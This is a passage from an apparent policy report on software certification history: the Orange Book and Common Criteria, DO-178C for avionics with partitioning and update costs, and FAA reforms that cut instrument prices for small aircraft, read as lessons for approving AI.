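One reason was that, by the time of the field tests, the VAX models that could run the kernel were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. Five years passed between the working prototype and the full field tests, so evaluators can't have caused most of this delay. But Digital was building to A1 standards throughout those years, which meant more specification and record-keeping than an ordinary product needed.

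The kernel also lacked features that buyers wanted. To save development time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the common way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations. A quicker project might have reached the market before that change, but it would still have needed Ethernet.

Export rules were a separate obstacle. The State Department tightly controlled foreign sales of operating systems rated B3 or A1, and Digital expected trouble selling the kernel even to close NATO allies. Faster evaluation would not have eased these restrictions, because the rating itself triggered them.

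Digital based the decision on expected demand. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that Digital had plans to deal with the old hardware and the missing features but was not convinced that sales would ever repay the cost. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. Digital never put the kernel on sale, so there are no sales figures to show who was right.

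### What government buyers did

The Orange Book was meant to lead vendors to start at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build the higher classes as demand grew. Its developers called B1 "training wheels". Lipner writes that by 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed evaluation at B2 or above. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, but gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

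Some agencies tried to require high ratings and failed. When the Air Force asked for a system rated B2 or equivalent, a procurement officer learned that only one product, Honeywell's Multics, could qualify in time. According to Schaefer, the officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive. Many other contracts specified A1 where B1 would have been enough, and one required A2, a class that did not exist.

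Requirements could also disappear during a purchase. A participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would ask for strong security and then see the requirements "waived, watered down". Buyers could get cheaper, newer equipment that way. One of Ferreira and colleagues' interviewees feared the same thing, and MacKenzie and Pottinger's participant had seen it happen. But one person's testimony can't show how often agencies bought unrated systems.

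Even the evaluation centre's leaders preferred unrated products. Schaefer could not persuade the director or most of the office chiefs to use anything on the centre's own list of rated products, including the Multics system that the centre ran for its evaluators.

Buyers had practical reasons to avoid mandatory controls. Under an older scheme on ADEPT-50, a computer system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, a new file took on the combined restrictions of everything its author had opened in that session, so colleagues often could not read it. In a later Navy experiment with email, a system based on mandatory controls proved almost unusable. Commercial customers had even less use for secrecy labels. Banks, for example, worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about leaks.

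In 1987 the government set a more modest goal of C2 by 1992 for agencies that handled national-security information. Completed evaluations across all classes rose from four in 1991 to 17 in 1994. Lipner thinks the policy worked largely by default, because vendors had their standard products rated and agencies could hardly buy a major operating system without a C2 evaluation. So the policy worked where compliance required little more than what vendors already sold, which is relevant now that agencies want security approval for AI.

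A rating didn't guarantee that buyers used the product as evaluators had tested it. In 1996 the C2 rating of Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and a disabled floppy-disk drive. The armed forces were increasingly using Windows NT, and any machine they connected to a network fell outside the rating.

### The Common Criteria and the retreat from high levels

Only American vendors could use the Orange Book scheme, so other countries set up their own. A vendor selling on both sides of the Atlantic therefore had to pay for two evaluations. The Common Criteria replaced the competing standards in 1999. By the mid-2010s, 17 countries were running evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

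The new standard also corrected what European officials saw as a mistake in the Orange Book, where each class fixed both the features and the strength of the evidence. A vendor with a simple product could not obtain the strongest evidence without adding all the features of an A1 system. The Common Criteria let buyers choose features and assurance levels separately. Schaefer dislikes the change because he thinks buyers will struggle to compare many slightly different requirements.

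Early Common Criteria evaluations still involved long design documents and frequent disputes over interpretation. Meanwhile, independent researchers had begun finding flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. This is evidence against ordinary evaluations, but it is weak evidence about A1 because hardly any A1 systems were in use.

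Member countries began questioning the process around 2005. They eventually decided that examining designs in detail brought no benefit, and moved to short lists of security features with set tests for each. In 2014 the American body that ran the scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and that it would now test only specific functions. This ended the kind of evaluation that the Orange Book had introduced for commercial operating systems. Lipner could find only one surviving high-assurance product, a descendant of SCOMP.

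### Slow evaluation or weak demand

Schaefer and Lipner disagree about what went wrong. Schaefer says slow, overcautious evaluation drove vendors away, because they couldn't predict how much time or money a rating would take. He knew of vendors who abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete while evaluators debated interpretations. Lipner says government was too small a market to change what vendors built, and that neither government nor commercial customers valued what the Orange Book required. Lipner's account supports his own decision to cancel the VAX kernel, and Schaefer's criticises the centre where he worked.

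MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which both were right. Proof and evaluation made secure products late and expensive, so buyers chose newer and cheaper ones. Vendors then had to recover their costs from fewer customers, which raised prices further. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* likewise says commercial products lack these controls because development costs are high and users are few.

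SCOMP's sales suggest that weak demand was a problem even without a long wait. SCOMP received its A1 rating only two years after the Orange Book appeared, yet Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. Buyers may have disliked the mandatory controls or the hardware, so the sales alone don't show that they were indifferent to assurance.

When Honeywell later planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would attract at most 5% more customers than a B3 rating. The two classes have the same features, so the estimate isolates how much A1's extra evidence would matter to customers. Honeywell then stopped its formal verification work and aimed for B3.

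The estimate was a forecast made in a market where, by one participant's account, agencies waived or weakened strong security requirements. If vendors could have counted on agencies to insist on A1, Honeywell would have had more reason to pay for the proof. Because they couldn't, the Orange Book's history can't show whether guaranteed sales would have kept vendors going long enough for evaluation to become faster.

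## Airliner software: the cost, the updates and the partitions

Airlines may carry passengers only in aircraft that the authorities have approved, including the software. Suppliers of aircraft software therefore have customers who must insist on certification. Vendors of secure operating systems never had such customers. The aircraft software standard, DO-178, first appeared in 1982, a year before the Orange Book, and engineers now use its fourth version, DO-178C.

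### From a hazard to a level

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes a process that starts with the aircraft and reaches the code late. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as steering or managing fuel, and work out what would happen if each one stopped, went wrong or ran when it shouldn't. A malfunction is often more dangerous than a loss of function. The engineers then change the design to make the worst outcomes rarer, for example by adding a backup. Additions can bring new hazards, so they repeat the analysis. For example, a system that puts out fires in the cargo hold may fail or go off when there is no fire.

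The remaining hazards determine the level of each piece of software. The descriptions, objectives and coverage rules in this table follow *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025). The counts of independent objectives come from the annex to DO-178C.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Of these, independent | What tests must exercise |
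|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | A crew much less able to cope with trouble | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

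An objective is something the developer must show, such as that the code complies with the requirements. Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking, though both may work for the same company. The number of objectives rises most from level D to level C. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but six times as many need an independent checker, and the tests are much more demanding.

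The FAA doesn't employ enough people to watch all this work, so it relies largely on designated engineering representatives, who work for the developer but have FAA approval. They review the project at set stages, and Rushby thinks they may understand a system better than an outsider would.

### Tracing and test coverage

Traceability links each requirement to its code and tests, and coverage is how much of the code those tests run. Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. One test in which the warning sounds may run every statement, as level C requires. Level B also requires a test in which the warning does not sound.

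Now suppose the programmer wrote "or" where the requirement has "and". The warning still sounds when the aircraft is low with its gear up, and it stays silent when the aircraft is high with its gear down, so both level B tests pass. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The developer therefore adds a test with the aircraft high and the gear up, which fails because the faulty program sounds the warning. A decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 such tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination. Rushby explains that developers must derive the tests from the requirements, so they can reach this coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

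None of this measures how often the software fails, although aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. Rushby's answer is that more checking raises the chance that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If it has none, it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. As a rough rule,

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

From known incidents, Rushby guesses that recent software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, which might show that even imperfect software fails less than once in 1,000 hours. The standard would then have to account only for the remaining factor of 10,000. This rough estimate rests on guesses, but it suggests that level A software may fall well short of the target of one failure in a billion hours without anyone noticing.

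### What certification adds to the bill

Measuring the cost of certification directly would require building the same software twice, once to the standard and once with equal care but no regulator. Companies do not publish their internal data, so the best substitute is an FAA-commissioned survey. In *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) analysed replies from 292 people who worked with DO-178B, the version of the standard then in force. For several activities, they asked what the work cost and how much of it the company would do if the standard did not require it. The second answer helps separate the cost of certification from the cost of careful engineering.

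| Activity | Called the cost substantial or worse | Would do as much, or almost, without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% |
| Independent checking | 48% | 59% |
| Proving that software tools are reliable | 40% | Under 37% |
| MC/DC (level A only) | 75% | 24% |

Most respondents would continue the first three activities anyway, so much of that cost comes from careful engineering rather than certification. MC/DC is the clearest case of a cost that certification imposes. About 71% of those who answered for level A had rarely or never found an error with it. But 21 of the 116 who had found errors with it said that some were safety-critical.

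Certification also adds paperwork and delays. About 55% of respondents had to revise documents late in a project with no effect on safety or maintenance, and in most of those cases the revisions delayed approval. Like Orange Book vendors, respondents complained that evaluators interpreted the standard differently. Of 52 people who had dealt with more than one FAA office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance, and most of those 39 reported major extra costs.

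The survey is old, and people who wanted lighter rules had a reason to exaggerate. It also reports opinions about cost rather than amounts of money. But it undermines any estimate that counts all the work done under DO-178 as a cost of certification.

Costs also depend on how a company organises the work. Umer compared two level A projects. One followed the traditional sequence of requirements, design, code and tests. The other worked in short cycles, with separate teams for testing and documents and with certification staff involved throughout. The second used 76% less effort per requirement, although repeating tests in every cycle added work. With only two projects, differences between the products or the staff could explain much of the gap. But both projects met the same standard, so the comparison suggests that some of the effort companies blame on DO-178C comes from how they choose to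 work.

### Reusing evidence after a change

The trace records also help when the software changes. In a change impact analysis, the developer follows the links from the altered requirement or code to everything the change could affect, including timing and memory use. They then repeat the affected checks and reuse the other evidence. In the survey by Hayhurst and colleagues, 91% of respondents used traceability to choose which tests to rerun, and 81% used it to analyse the effects of a change.

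A developer can also reuse software from one aircraft on another. DO-178C calls such software "previously developed software", and the developer must check whether the new aircraft uses it differently or needs a higher level. A program approved at level C would have to meet the nine objectives that level C leaves out, and pass more independent checks and much stronger tests, before it could be used at level A. For components that many products share, such as operating systems and communication software, an FAA circular lets suppliers reuse their evidence in later certifications.

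These rules apply at every level, whereas the Orange Book's maintenance programme excluded the classes with the most expensive evidence. But in the 1999 survey, more than half of respondents called FAA policy insufficient in almost every special area it covered, including reuse, partitioning and the classification of changes. The FAA later supplemented DO-178B with its *Software Approval Guidelines*, an order to the agency's certification staff.

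The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, which limits credit. An operating system can have a full set of evidence but no certificate of its own. Rushby explains why with an incident during take-off, when false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched made an aircraft retract its leading-edge slats, which help a wing produce lift at low speed. An evaluator who looked at either system alone could easily have missed the danger.

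### Sharing one computer

Aircraft functions used to run on separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop it from calculating. Modern airliners use integrated modular avionics, in which many functions share computers and a network. Without partitions to keep the programs apart, every program would have to meet the assurance level of the most critical one.

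A memory partition confines a program to its own area of memory, and the hardware blocks any attempt to write outside it. A time partition gives each program fixed slots in a repeating timetable. When a slot ends, the operating system stops the program, even if it hasn't finished. A level D program stuck in a loop can therefore waste only its own slots.

The developer must show that no program can get around these barriers, including through the shared network, and that the barriers hold after a random hardware fault. Software that enforces a partition needs the same level of evidence as the most critical program it protects. The settings matter too, because a correct operating system will still enforce a wrong timetable. Rushby notes that the configuration of one such computer may take hundreds of thousands of lines.

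DO-297, the guidance for integrated modular avionics, divides approval into stages. Evaluators can accept the computer and its operating system first, then each program on it, then all the programs running together, and finally the system in the aircraft. A later project can reuse evidence for a module or program that evaluators have accepted. In practice, according to Rushby, the developer has to show that each function works both alone and on a fully loaded computer. A new program therefore always requires some testing alongside the other programs.

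### An update to one partition

Take a computer with a timetable that repeats every 100 milliseconds. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Software | Level | Time in each cycle | Cost of first approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and settings | A | 5 ms | $10 million |
| Fuel controller | A | 40 ms | $20 million |
| Flight planner | C | 30 ms | $5 million |
| Maintenance logger | D | 10 ms | $1 million |
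| Spare | – | 15 ms | – |

The developer wants the logger to record one more sensor. In the change impact analysis, the developer finds one new requirement, some new code in the logger and no change to what the logger sends other programs. The logger now needs at most 9 milliseconds, up from 7, and still fits its slot. Retesting the logger costs $300,000, and joint tests with the computer fully loaded cost another $200,000. The evidence for the fuel controller, the planner and the operating system remains valid.

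The update costs $500,000 instead of $36 million. In the earlier model, where each month of delay adds $0.5 million to the monthly loss, this shortens the best interval between approvals from 12 months to about six weeks.

Either of two small differences would undo this result. If the new logger needed 12 milliseconds, the developer could use the spare time, but would have to alter the timetable and show again that the other programs met their deadlines. If the fuel controller began to rely on the logger's new reading, a fault in the logger could become catastrophic, so the developer would have to reopen the hazard analysis, and the logger might need level A evidence. Partitioning keeps the work of an update small only while critical functions don't depend on the part that changes, and the same would be true if a neural network replaced the logger.

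### Automating the evidence

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) programme to let evaluators judge evidence faster. The programme divides the work into generating evidence, organising it and building an argument from it. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes the tools that a team from SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington developed for generating evidence.

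Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English that software can interpret. One tool uses them to generate tests and the correct result for each. Another, a model checker, searches for ways the requirements could violate a safety property. Further tools look for errors in the code, such as using speed through the air where a calculation needs speed over the ground. A database stores the results, and a program tracks which claims still have valid evidence as the design changes. This would help with incremental credit, because the developer could see at once what an update had invalidated.

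The team tried the tools on a safety module for ArduCopter, a drone control system. The module detects problems such as a low battery or a lost satellite signal and chooses a response. The team generated requirements checks, tests and other evidence and loaded the results into the database. The trial tested whether the tools could produce evidence for real software, not how much sooner the FAA would approve an airliner. Measuring that would require evaluators to judge comparable projects with and without the tools.

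Automation also moves some of the burden onto the tools. A faulty test generator may miss the same error in every project that uses it. Shankar and colleagues accept that proving a tool sound can be expensive, but expect to spread the cost over many uses. Such proof is worth having, because 57% of respondents to the 1999 survey with experience of tool approval had found an error in a verification tool during the process.

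### Signs of lag

DO-178B dates from 1992 and its successor, DO-178C, from 2012. Work on the new version started in March 2005 and took almost seven years. Much of the committee's effort went into supplements on newer methods, including object-oriented programming and mathematical proof. Developers could propose such methods earlier, but Rushby explains that they had trouble getting credit for them. For example, DO-178B often used the word "test", so a company that proved a property mathematically might have to test for it as well.

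Multicore processors are a clearer case of approved technology falling behind. A core is the part of a chip that runs a program. Ordinary computers with two cores were on sale by 2005. In 2021, Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* quoted a director at Green Hills Software who still called interference between cores the biggest challenge for certification under DO-178C. Green Hills sells an operating system that reduces this interference, so it had an interest in stressing the problem.

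Multiple cores do make this harder, though, because they weaken the partitions that separate programs in time. On a single core, the fuel controller has the processor to itself during its slot. With two cores, the logger can run at the same time and make the fuel controller wait for shared memory. A level D program can then delay a level A program without breaking into its memory or taking its slot. Testers can't try every possible conflict, so the developer has to limit interference by design. A cautious developer can also switch off all but one core, but this loses the extra computing power.

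The 16 years between these dates don't measure the delay in approval, since suppliers may have had multicore systems approved before 2021 despite the difficulty. It is also unclear how much airlines lost. A fuel controller needs predictable timing more than speed, and passengers won't notice an older chip. But Rushby reports that the amount of software on aircraft has historically doubled every two years, so designers have reason to want more computing power.

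### Machine learning in late 2026

Neither Europe nor the United States has settled general rules for machine learning on aircraft. EASA sorts AI by its relationship to people. Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. Level 1 assists a person, and level 2 can decide or act under human oversight. Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. (These levels are separate from DO-178C's A to E.)

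EASA's proposal of November 2025 covers the two middle levels. It sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. A second proposal is meant to adapt these standards to particular parts of aviation, but Ryan reports that it had not appeared by September 2026. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and gave the public ten weeks to comment.

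If the joint American and European committee meets its December target, its machine-learning standard will have taken about as long to develop as DO-178C did. Since the committee began work in 2019, AI developers have gone from building image classifiers to building general-purpose chatbots and agents.

Until a general standard exists, American developers can negotiate with the FAA case by case. The FAA treats DO-178 as one acceptable way to show compliance, so a company may agree on another with the agency, as Collins Aerospace did for its altitude adviser. But the first company to use a new method has to work out with the FAA what evidence will count.

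Developers already have more ambitious products. In September, EASA showed ten AI systems, chosen from 50 entries, at a conference in Cologne. One helps crews compare options during a flight, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. Such demonstrations show that companies want to sell cockpit AI, but they don't show how much it would improve flying.

### Customers who cannot leave

Airlines can't lawfully install uncertified avionics, even if they find the certified ones slow or expensive, so their continued use of approved software isn't evidence that they find it adequate. Owners of small aircraft have more freedom and can use some uncertified instruments.

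Armed forces also have more freedom to depart from the standard. A supplier told Military Embedded Systems that the US Defense Department had long resisted civil certification because of the cost. Vance Hilderman of AFuzion, which sells certification services, said that developers had been "a little less formal about DO-178C" when forces needed drones quickly in Iraq and Afghanistan. He said that by 2021 armed forces around the world treated the standard as almost mandatory, partly because countries buying American drones flew them over civilians. These are recollections from people who sell certified products or certification services, but they suggest that urgent need can lead a customer to relax the standard when the law allows it.

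Whether the airlines' lack of choice makes passengers safer depends on how much of aviation's safety comes from the standard. When Rushby wrote, investigators had attributed no crash of a passenger flight to a software error. Rushby gives several possible reasons besides DO-178: investigators study every accident, a few experienced companies build the systems, and new generations of aircraft come 10 or 20 years apart. The slow pace may help by giving the people who write standards time to learn from each generation.

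Among survey respondents who had never worked on a system with a serious software-related error, 63% said DO-178B had contributed little or nothing to that record. Of all respondents, 28% had worked on a system whose software-related errors led to a service bulletin or a mandatory safety order. Of the 146 causes they named, 69 involved requirements and 35 were coding errors.

Much of DO-178C concerns whether the code matches its requirements, so it is less likely to catch requirements that are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software behaved as its designers had specified, so testing more of the code would not have corrected the decision to let it rely on one sensor.

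Certified software has also prevented many deaths. Rushby credits improved ground-proximity warnings, which depend on software, with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes had caused half of all aviation deaths. Each year of delay in approving such a system would have led to more deaths, but a faulty system could also have killed people by distracting crews or leading them to ignore its warnings.

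## Small aircraft: certified instruments and cheaper uncertified ones

Private pilots, unlike airlines, can choose to fly with uncertified instruments. The FAA requires certified equipment in the instrument panel of a factory-built aircraft, but someone who builds an aircraft at home, usually from a kit, can register it as experimental and install uncertified instruments. Pilots of either type of aircraft can also carry a portable GPS unit or a tablet. Similar certified and uncertified instruments are therefore sold under the same regulator, and comparing their prices gives a rough idea of how much certification adds.

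To sell an instrument for factory-built aircraft, a company traditionally needed two approvals. One showed that the instrument met a technical standard. The other, a supplemental type certificate, allowed owners to install it in particular models. The company had to show that the electronics would survive lightning and strong radio signals, and that the software met a standard such as DO-178C. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *FAA ready for next step in simplifying certification*, these standards were virtually the same for a light single-engine aircraft as for a jumbo jet.

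### Two prices for similar instruments

An angle-of-attack indicator shows how steeply the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing stalls and the pilot may lose control. Losing control is the leading cause of fatal accidents in private flying. Greg Bowles, who worked for a manufacturers' association and co-chaired the FAA's rule-making committee on small aircraft, compared prices for one such indicator in an interview for *Updating The Rules* (Baldwin, 2013). Congressman Tom Petri gave similar figures in a House debate (Congressional Record, *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013*, 2013). The autopilot prices come from a joint FAA and industry group, cited by AOPA's president in *Time To Modernize!* (Baker, 2016). The display prices are one owner's estimate in a comment on *FAA makes certification rule change proposals public* (Spence, 2013).

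| Equipment | Amateur-built aircraft | Factory-built aircraft | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack indicator | $500–600 | $5,000–6,000 | Bowles |
| Angle-of-attack indicator | $800 | $5,000 | Petri |
| Autopilot | $2,500 | $10,000–15,000 | FAA and industry group |
| Electronic display | $4,000 | $20,000 | One owner |

Certification probably accounts for a good part of the price gap, since all four comparisons put the certified price at four to ten times the uncertified one. But Bowles went too far in calling the difference "purely a bureaucratic cost". The prices for factory-built aircraft include installation, which homebuilders often do themselves, and some of the certification work tests for real dangers, such as lightning. Most of the people quoting these prices were also campaigning for cheaper approval.

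For buyers of new aircraft, certified instruments arrived closer in time to uncertified ones. Cirrus, an American manufacturer, began delivering certified aircraft with electronic displays in 2002, and by 2006 about 92% of new piston-engined aircraft had them. Certified angle-of-attack indicators had also been on sale for years before the FAA relaxed its rules.

New certified aircraft kept up with the technology, but owners of older aircraft had to wait longer for affordable equipment, and much of the existing fleet was close to frozen. In 2013 the average small aircraft was 40 years old, and manufacturers were replacing less than 2% of the fleet each year, so most owners could get modern instruments only by fitting them to an old aircraft. TruTrak and Trio, which sold autopilots to homebuilders, were still seeking their first approvals for factory-built aircraft in 2017.

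### What the rule-making committee said

The FAA set up the committee in 2011 to review Part 23, its design rules for small aircraft. These rules classified aircraft by weight and often prescribed specific technical solutions. When a new technology did not fit, the FAA had to write "special conditions" for it, which could take years. Baldwin reports that better technology had often appeared by the time the FAA finished, and that the approved product was too expensive for most owners.

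In its 2013 report, the committee argued that lower certification costs would put more safety equipment in cockpits. It wanted the regulations to set safety goals and leave the technical details to industry standards, which committees could update more easily. It also recommended faster approval for safety equipment that no rule required. The stated aim was to double safety and halve certification costs. The FAA later acknowledged in *GA Fleet Modernization* that "real and perceived barriers" in its rules made safety improvements difficult.

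Bowles's best example was the handheld satellite navigator. Until about 2007, flying a working aircraft into the ground was usually about the second most common cause of fatal accidents in private flying. By 2012 it was no longer in the top ten. Bowles credited handheld devices, which pilots had adopted because they didn't need certification. The timing fits, but electronic displays with terrain maps were spreading during the same years, and Bowles did not compare pilots with and without the handheld devices.

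The devices also brought a new risk of distraction. Max Trescott, a flight instructor, told Baldwin that some pilots had failed instrument-flying tests because they were busy with equipment in their laps. But a pilot who carries an uncertified navigator can still go back to the certified instruments in the panel if the device fails, so portable devices are safer to allow than uncertified replacements for those instruments would be.

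Many owners went without new equipment. There is little evidence about how many switched to amateur-built aircraft to get cheaper instruments, but the owner who estimated the display prices offered to sign a waiver and convert his Piper to experimental status.

### Cheaper routes to approval

The FAA started with angle-of-attack indicators. In February 2014, *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (Hempe and Seipel, 2014) set out a simpler approval for indicators that supplement the required instruments. Manufacturers could follow an industry standard instead of Part 23, and owners could install the indicators as a minor modification, according to the Experimental Aircraft Association's *FAA Releases Relaxed AoA Policy for GA Aircraft* (2014). Flying's *AoA For The Masses?* was less favorable because the policy did not simplify approval of the installation itself.

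Manufacturers responded quickly. Four new indicators appeared at an air show that July, and more followed, according to the *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017) from GAJSC, a joint committee of the FAA and industry that had pressed for the change.

In March 2016 the FAA extended the idea to other equipment with its *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)*. The policy's simplest route covers equipment that no regulation requires, that makes only a minor change to the aircraft, and whose failure would have only minor effects. As with assurance levels, the FAA asks for less evidence where a failure would do less harm.

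*Seeing NORSEE Benefits*, an article by Croft in the FAA's own magazine, describes the early results. One manufacturer got a sun visor approved in six weeks, compared with 18 to 24 months by the usual route. Another estimated that getting a small multi-function display to market cost 90% less, but could not say it was faster. A 90% cut in approval costs would make it worth seeking approval about three times as often, by the square-root formula for approval intervals.

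By February 2019, however, the FAA had issued only about a dozen of these approvals, including some for USB chargers and tablet mounts. The engineer who managed the programme worked on it part-time, and about half the applicants had never dealt with the FAA. Autopilots that move the main flight controls did not qualify, because the FAA considered them a major change to the aircraft. According to AVweb's *FAA Eases Safety Gear Approvals*, some equipment approved under the policy could still need separate approval for installation.

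More capable instruments came through a different route. In spring 2016 the FAA let owners of several factory-built models install the Dynon D10, an electronic display from the amateur-built market. By summer, Garmin had approval to install its G5 display in some 560 models. Such a long list is a form of incremental credit, since Garmin does not have to start again for each model. This credit was harder to obtain for autopilots. In *An update on Dynon Certified projects*, Dynon apologised to customers because approval dates had slipped and some aircraft models had dropped off its list.

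The last change was the new Part 23, which replaced many detailed requirements with safety goals, as the committee had proposed. Congress had set a deadline of December 2015, but the FAA published the final rule a year late, as *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016). AOPA's *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance* repeats a claim that the rewrite and its industry standards made the G5 possible. But Garmin received its first approval for the G5 months before the final rule appeared, so the FAA's earlier policy changes probably mattered more.

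### Prices and uptake afterwards

Autopilot prices fell sharply. AVweb's *The Lure Of The Cheap Autopilot*, from about 2018, puts capable models from TruTrak, Garmin and Trio at around $5,000, while the cheapest installations had cost about $15,000 a decade earlier. Installed in a Cessna 172, the TruTrak model cost about $7,000, according to Plane & Pilot's *TruTrak Autopilot For Certificated Airplanes*. TruTrak's chief executive told AOPA that the company would have had to charge at least $10,000 to $15,000 if it had taken the traditional certification route.

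Cheaper electronics can't explain the whole fall in certified prices. In 2016 people building their own planes were already paying about $2,500 for autopilots with the same functions as certified ones that cost at least four times as much. The certified price came down after approval became easier.

Uptake is harder to measure. AOPA describes the first approvals of instruments from the amateur-built market as a big hit with customers but gives no sales figures. By 2017, more than three years after the FAA simplified approval of angle-of-attack instruments, GAJSC had not published a count of installations. The number of products on sale clearly rose, but that doesn't show how many aircraft carry them.

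### Whether newer instruments were safer

The case for faster approval depends on newer instruments preventing accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, tested whether electronic displays do so. Its study, summarised in its *Safety Recommendation* (2010), compared single-engine aircraft built from 2002 to 2006 with electronic displays to aircraft from the same period with dials. All the aircraft were certified, so the study compared new technology with old, not certified equipment with uncertified.

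The NTSB expected the new electronic displays to improve safety, but the results were mixed. According to Plane & Pilot, aircraft with electronic displays had 3.71 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2006 and 2007, compared with 3.77 for aircraft with dials. But the aircraft with electronic displays had more than twice the rate of fatal accidents, at 1.03 per 100,000 hours compared with 0.43.

However, the aircraft with electronic displays flew more long trips and more often in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal, while those with dials flew more training flights, which involve many minor landing accidents. The flight hours came from a survey that only a quarter to a third of owners answered. The NTSB acknowledged the differences in use and concluded only that the displays had not yet brought a significant improvement in safety.

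AOPA's Air Safety Institute then tried a closer comparison. Kenny (2012), in *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, followed more than 20,000 factory-built aircraft and separated them by type. The rates below are fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years from 2001 to 2010, calculated from Kenny's counts. (One aircraft in service for one year is one aircraft-year.)

| Aircraft | Dials | Electronic displays |
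|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28 | 0.9 (31 accidents) | 0.6 (4 accidents) |
| Older designs with 200 horsepower or more | 1.2 (60 accidents) | 0.7 (12 accidents) |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 1.9 (6 accidents) | 1.8 (43 accidents) |
| All of these | 1.1 (97 accidents) | 1.3 (59 accidents) |

Within each type, aircraft with electronic displays had a slightly or clearly lower rate of fatal accidents than those with dials, but their overall rate was higher. This is because the fast new Cirrus and Columbia designs, which had the most fatal accidents, made up about half the service time with electronic displays but under 4% of the time with dials. The overall rate therefore reflects the mix of aircraft more than the effect of the displays.

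The numbers are too small to prove that the displays helped, and Kenny had no data on flight hours for each model. Kenny also found that aircraft with electronic displays had more accidents during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings in all three groups. The increase was 12% in the Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28 and 23% in the more powerful older designs. Pilots may find speed and height harder to read from a moving scale than from a needle, or they may have been new to the displays.

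New displays can also fail in unfamiliar ways. In 2007 a blockage in the tube that measures airspeed caused one pilot's electronic display to lose airspeed, altitude and rate of climb. With conventional dials, the same blockage would have affected only the airspeed reading. The NTSB therefore recommended training pilots on the particular equipment they use.

Training also mattered in trials of angle-of-attack indicators. GAJSC describes research at the University of North Dakota in which pilots with an indicator lowered the nose about 0.7 degrees more on the final turn before landing, which helps avoid a stall. In a separate trial, pilots with more access to the indicators and more instruction in using them generally flew steadier approaches. But when researchers at one university simulated an engine failure, pilots who had the indicator but no training flew less steadily than the others.

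Later evidence is more favourable to new aircraft, though not specifically to their displays. Boyd and Howell (2020), in *Accident rates, causes, and occupant injury involving high-performance general aviation aircraft*, found that fatal accidents involving disorientation, loss of awareness or stalls were over 80% less frequent in Cirrus aircraft than in older designs. They recommend better avionics for older aircraft. But Kenny had found that Cirrus and Columbia aircraft with electronic displays had almost five times the rate of fatal stall accidents of a combined group of comparable older designs with dials or displays. Almost all Cirrus aircraft had electronic displays in Kenny's period too, so the displays alone can't explain the difference between the two findings. Training, or improvements to the aircraft and its avionics, may have contributed.

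Private flying as a whole also became safer, with the fatal accident rate falling from 1.33 per 100,000 hours in 2009 to 0.98 in 2016, according to AVweb. Most of that fall came before the cheaper autopilots reached factory-built aircraft, so they can't have caused it. The share of voluntary safety reports involving automation rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 11.2% in 2024, according to General Aviation News (2026), though this may partly reflect how many more aircraft now have it.

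### Why homebuilt accident rates don't settle the question

Comparing accident rates for amateur-built and factory-built aircraft doesn't isolate the effect of certified instruments, because the two groups also differ in who designed, built and maintains the aircraft. A homebuilder can make a mistake in the engine or fuel system, and the first flights test the builder's work as well as the pilot's skill. Such differences can matter a lot. In Kenny's figures, even among factory-built aircraft, the type of aircraft affected the fatal accident rate more than the type of display did.

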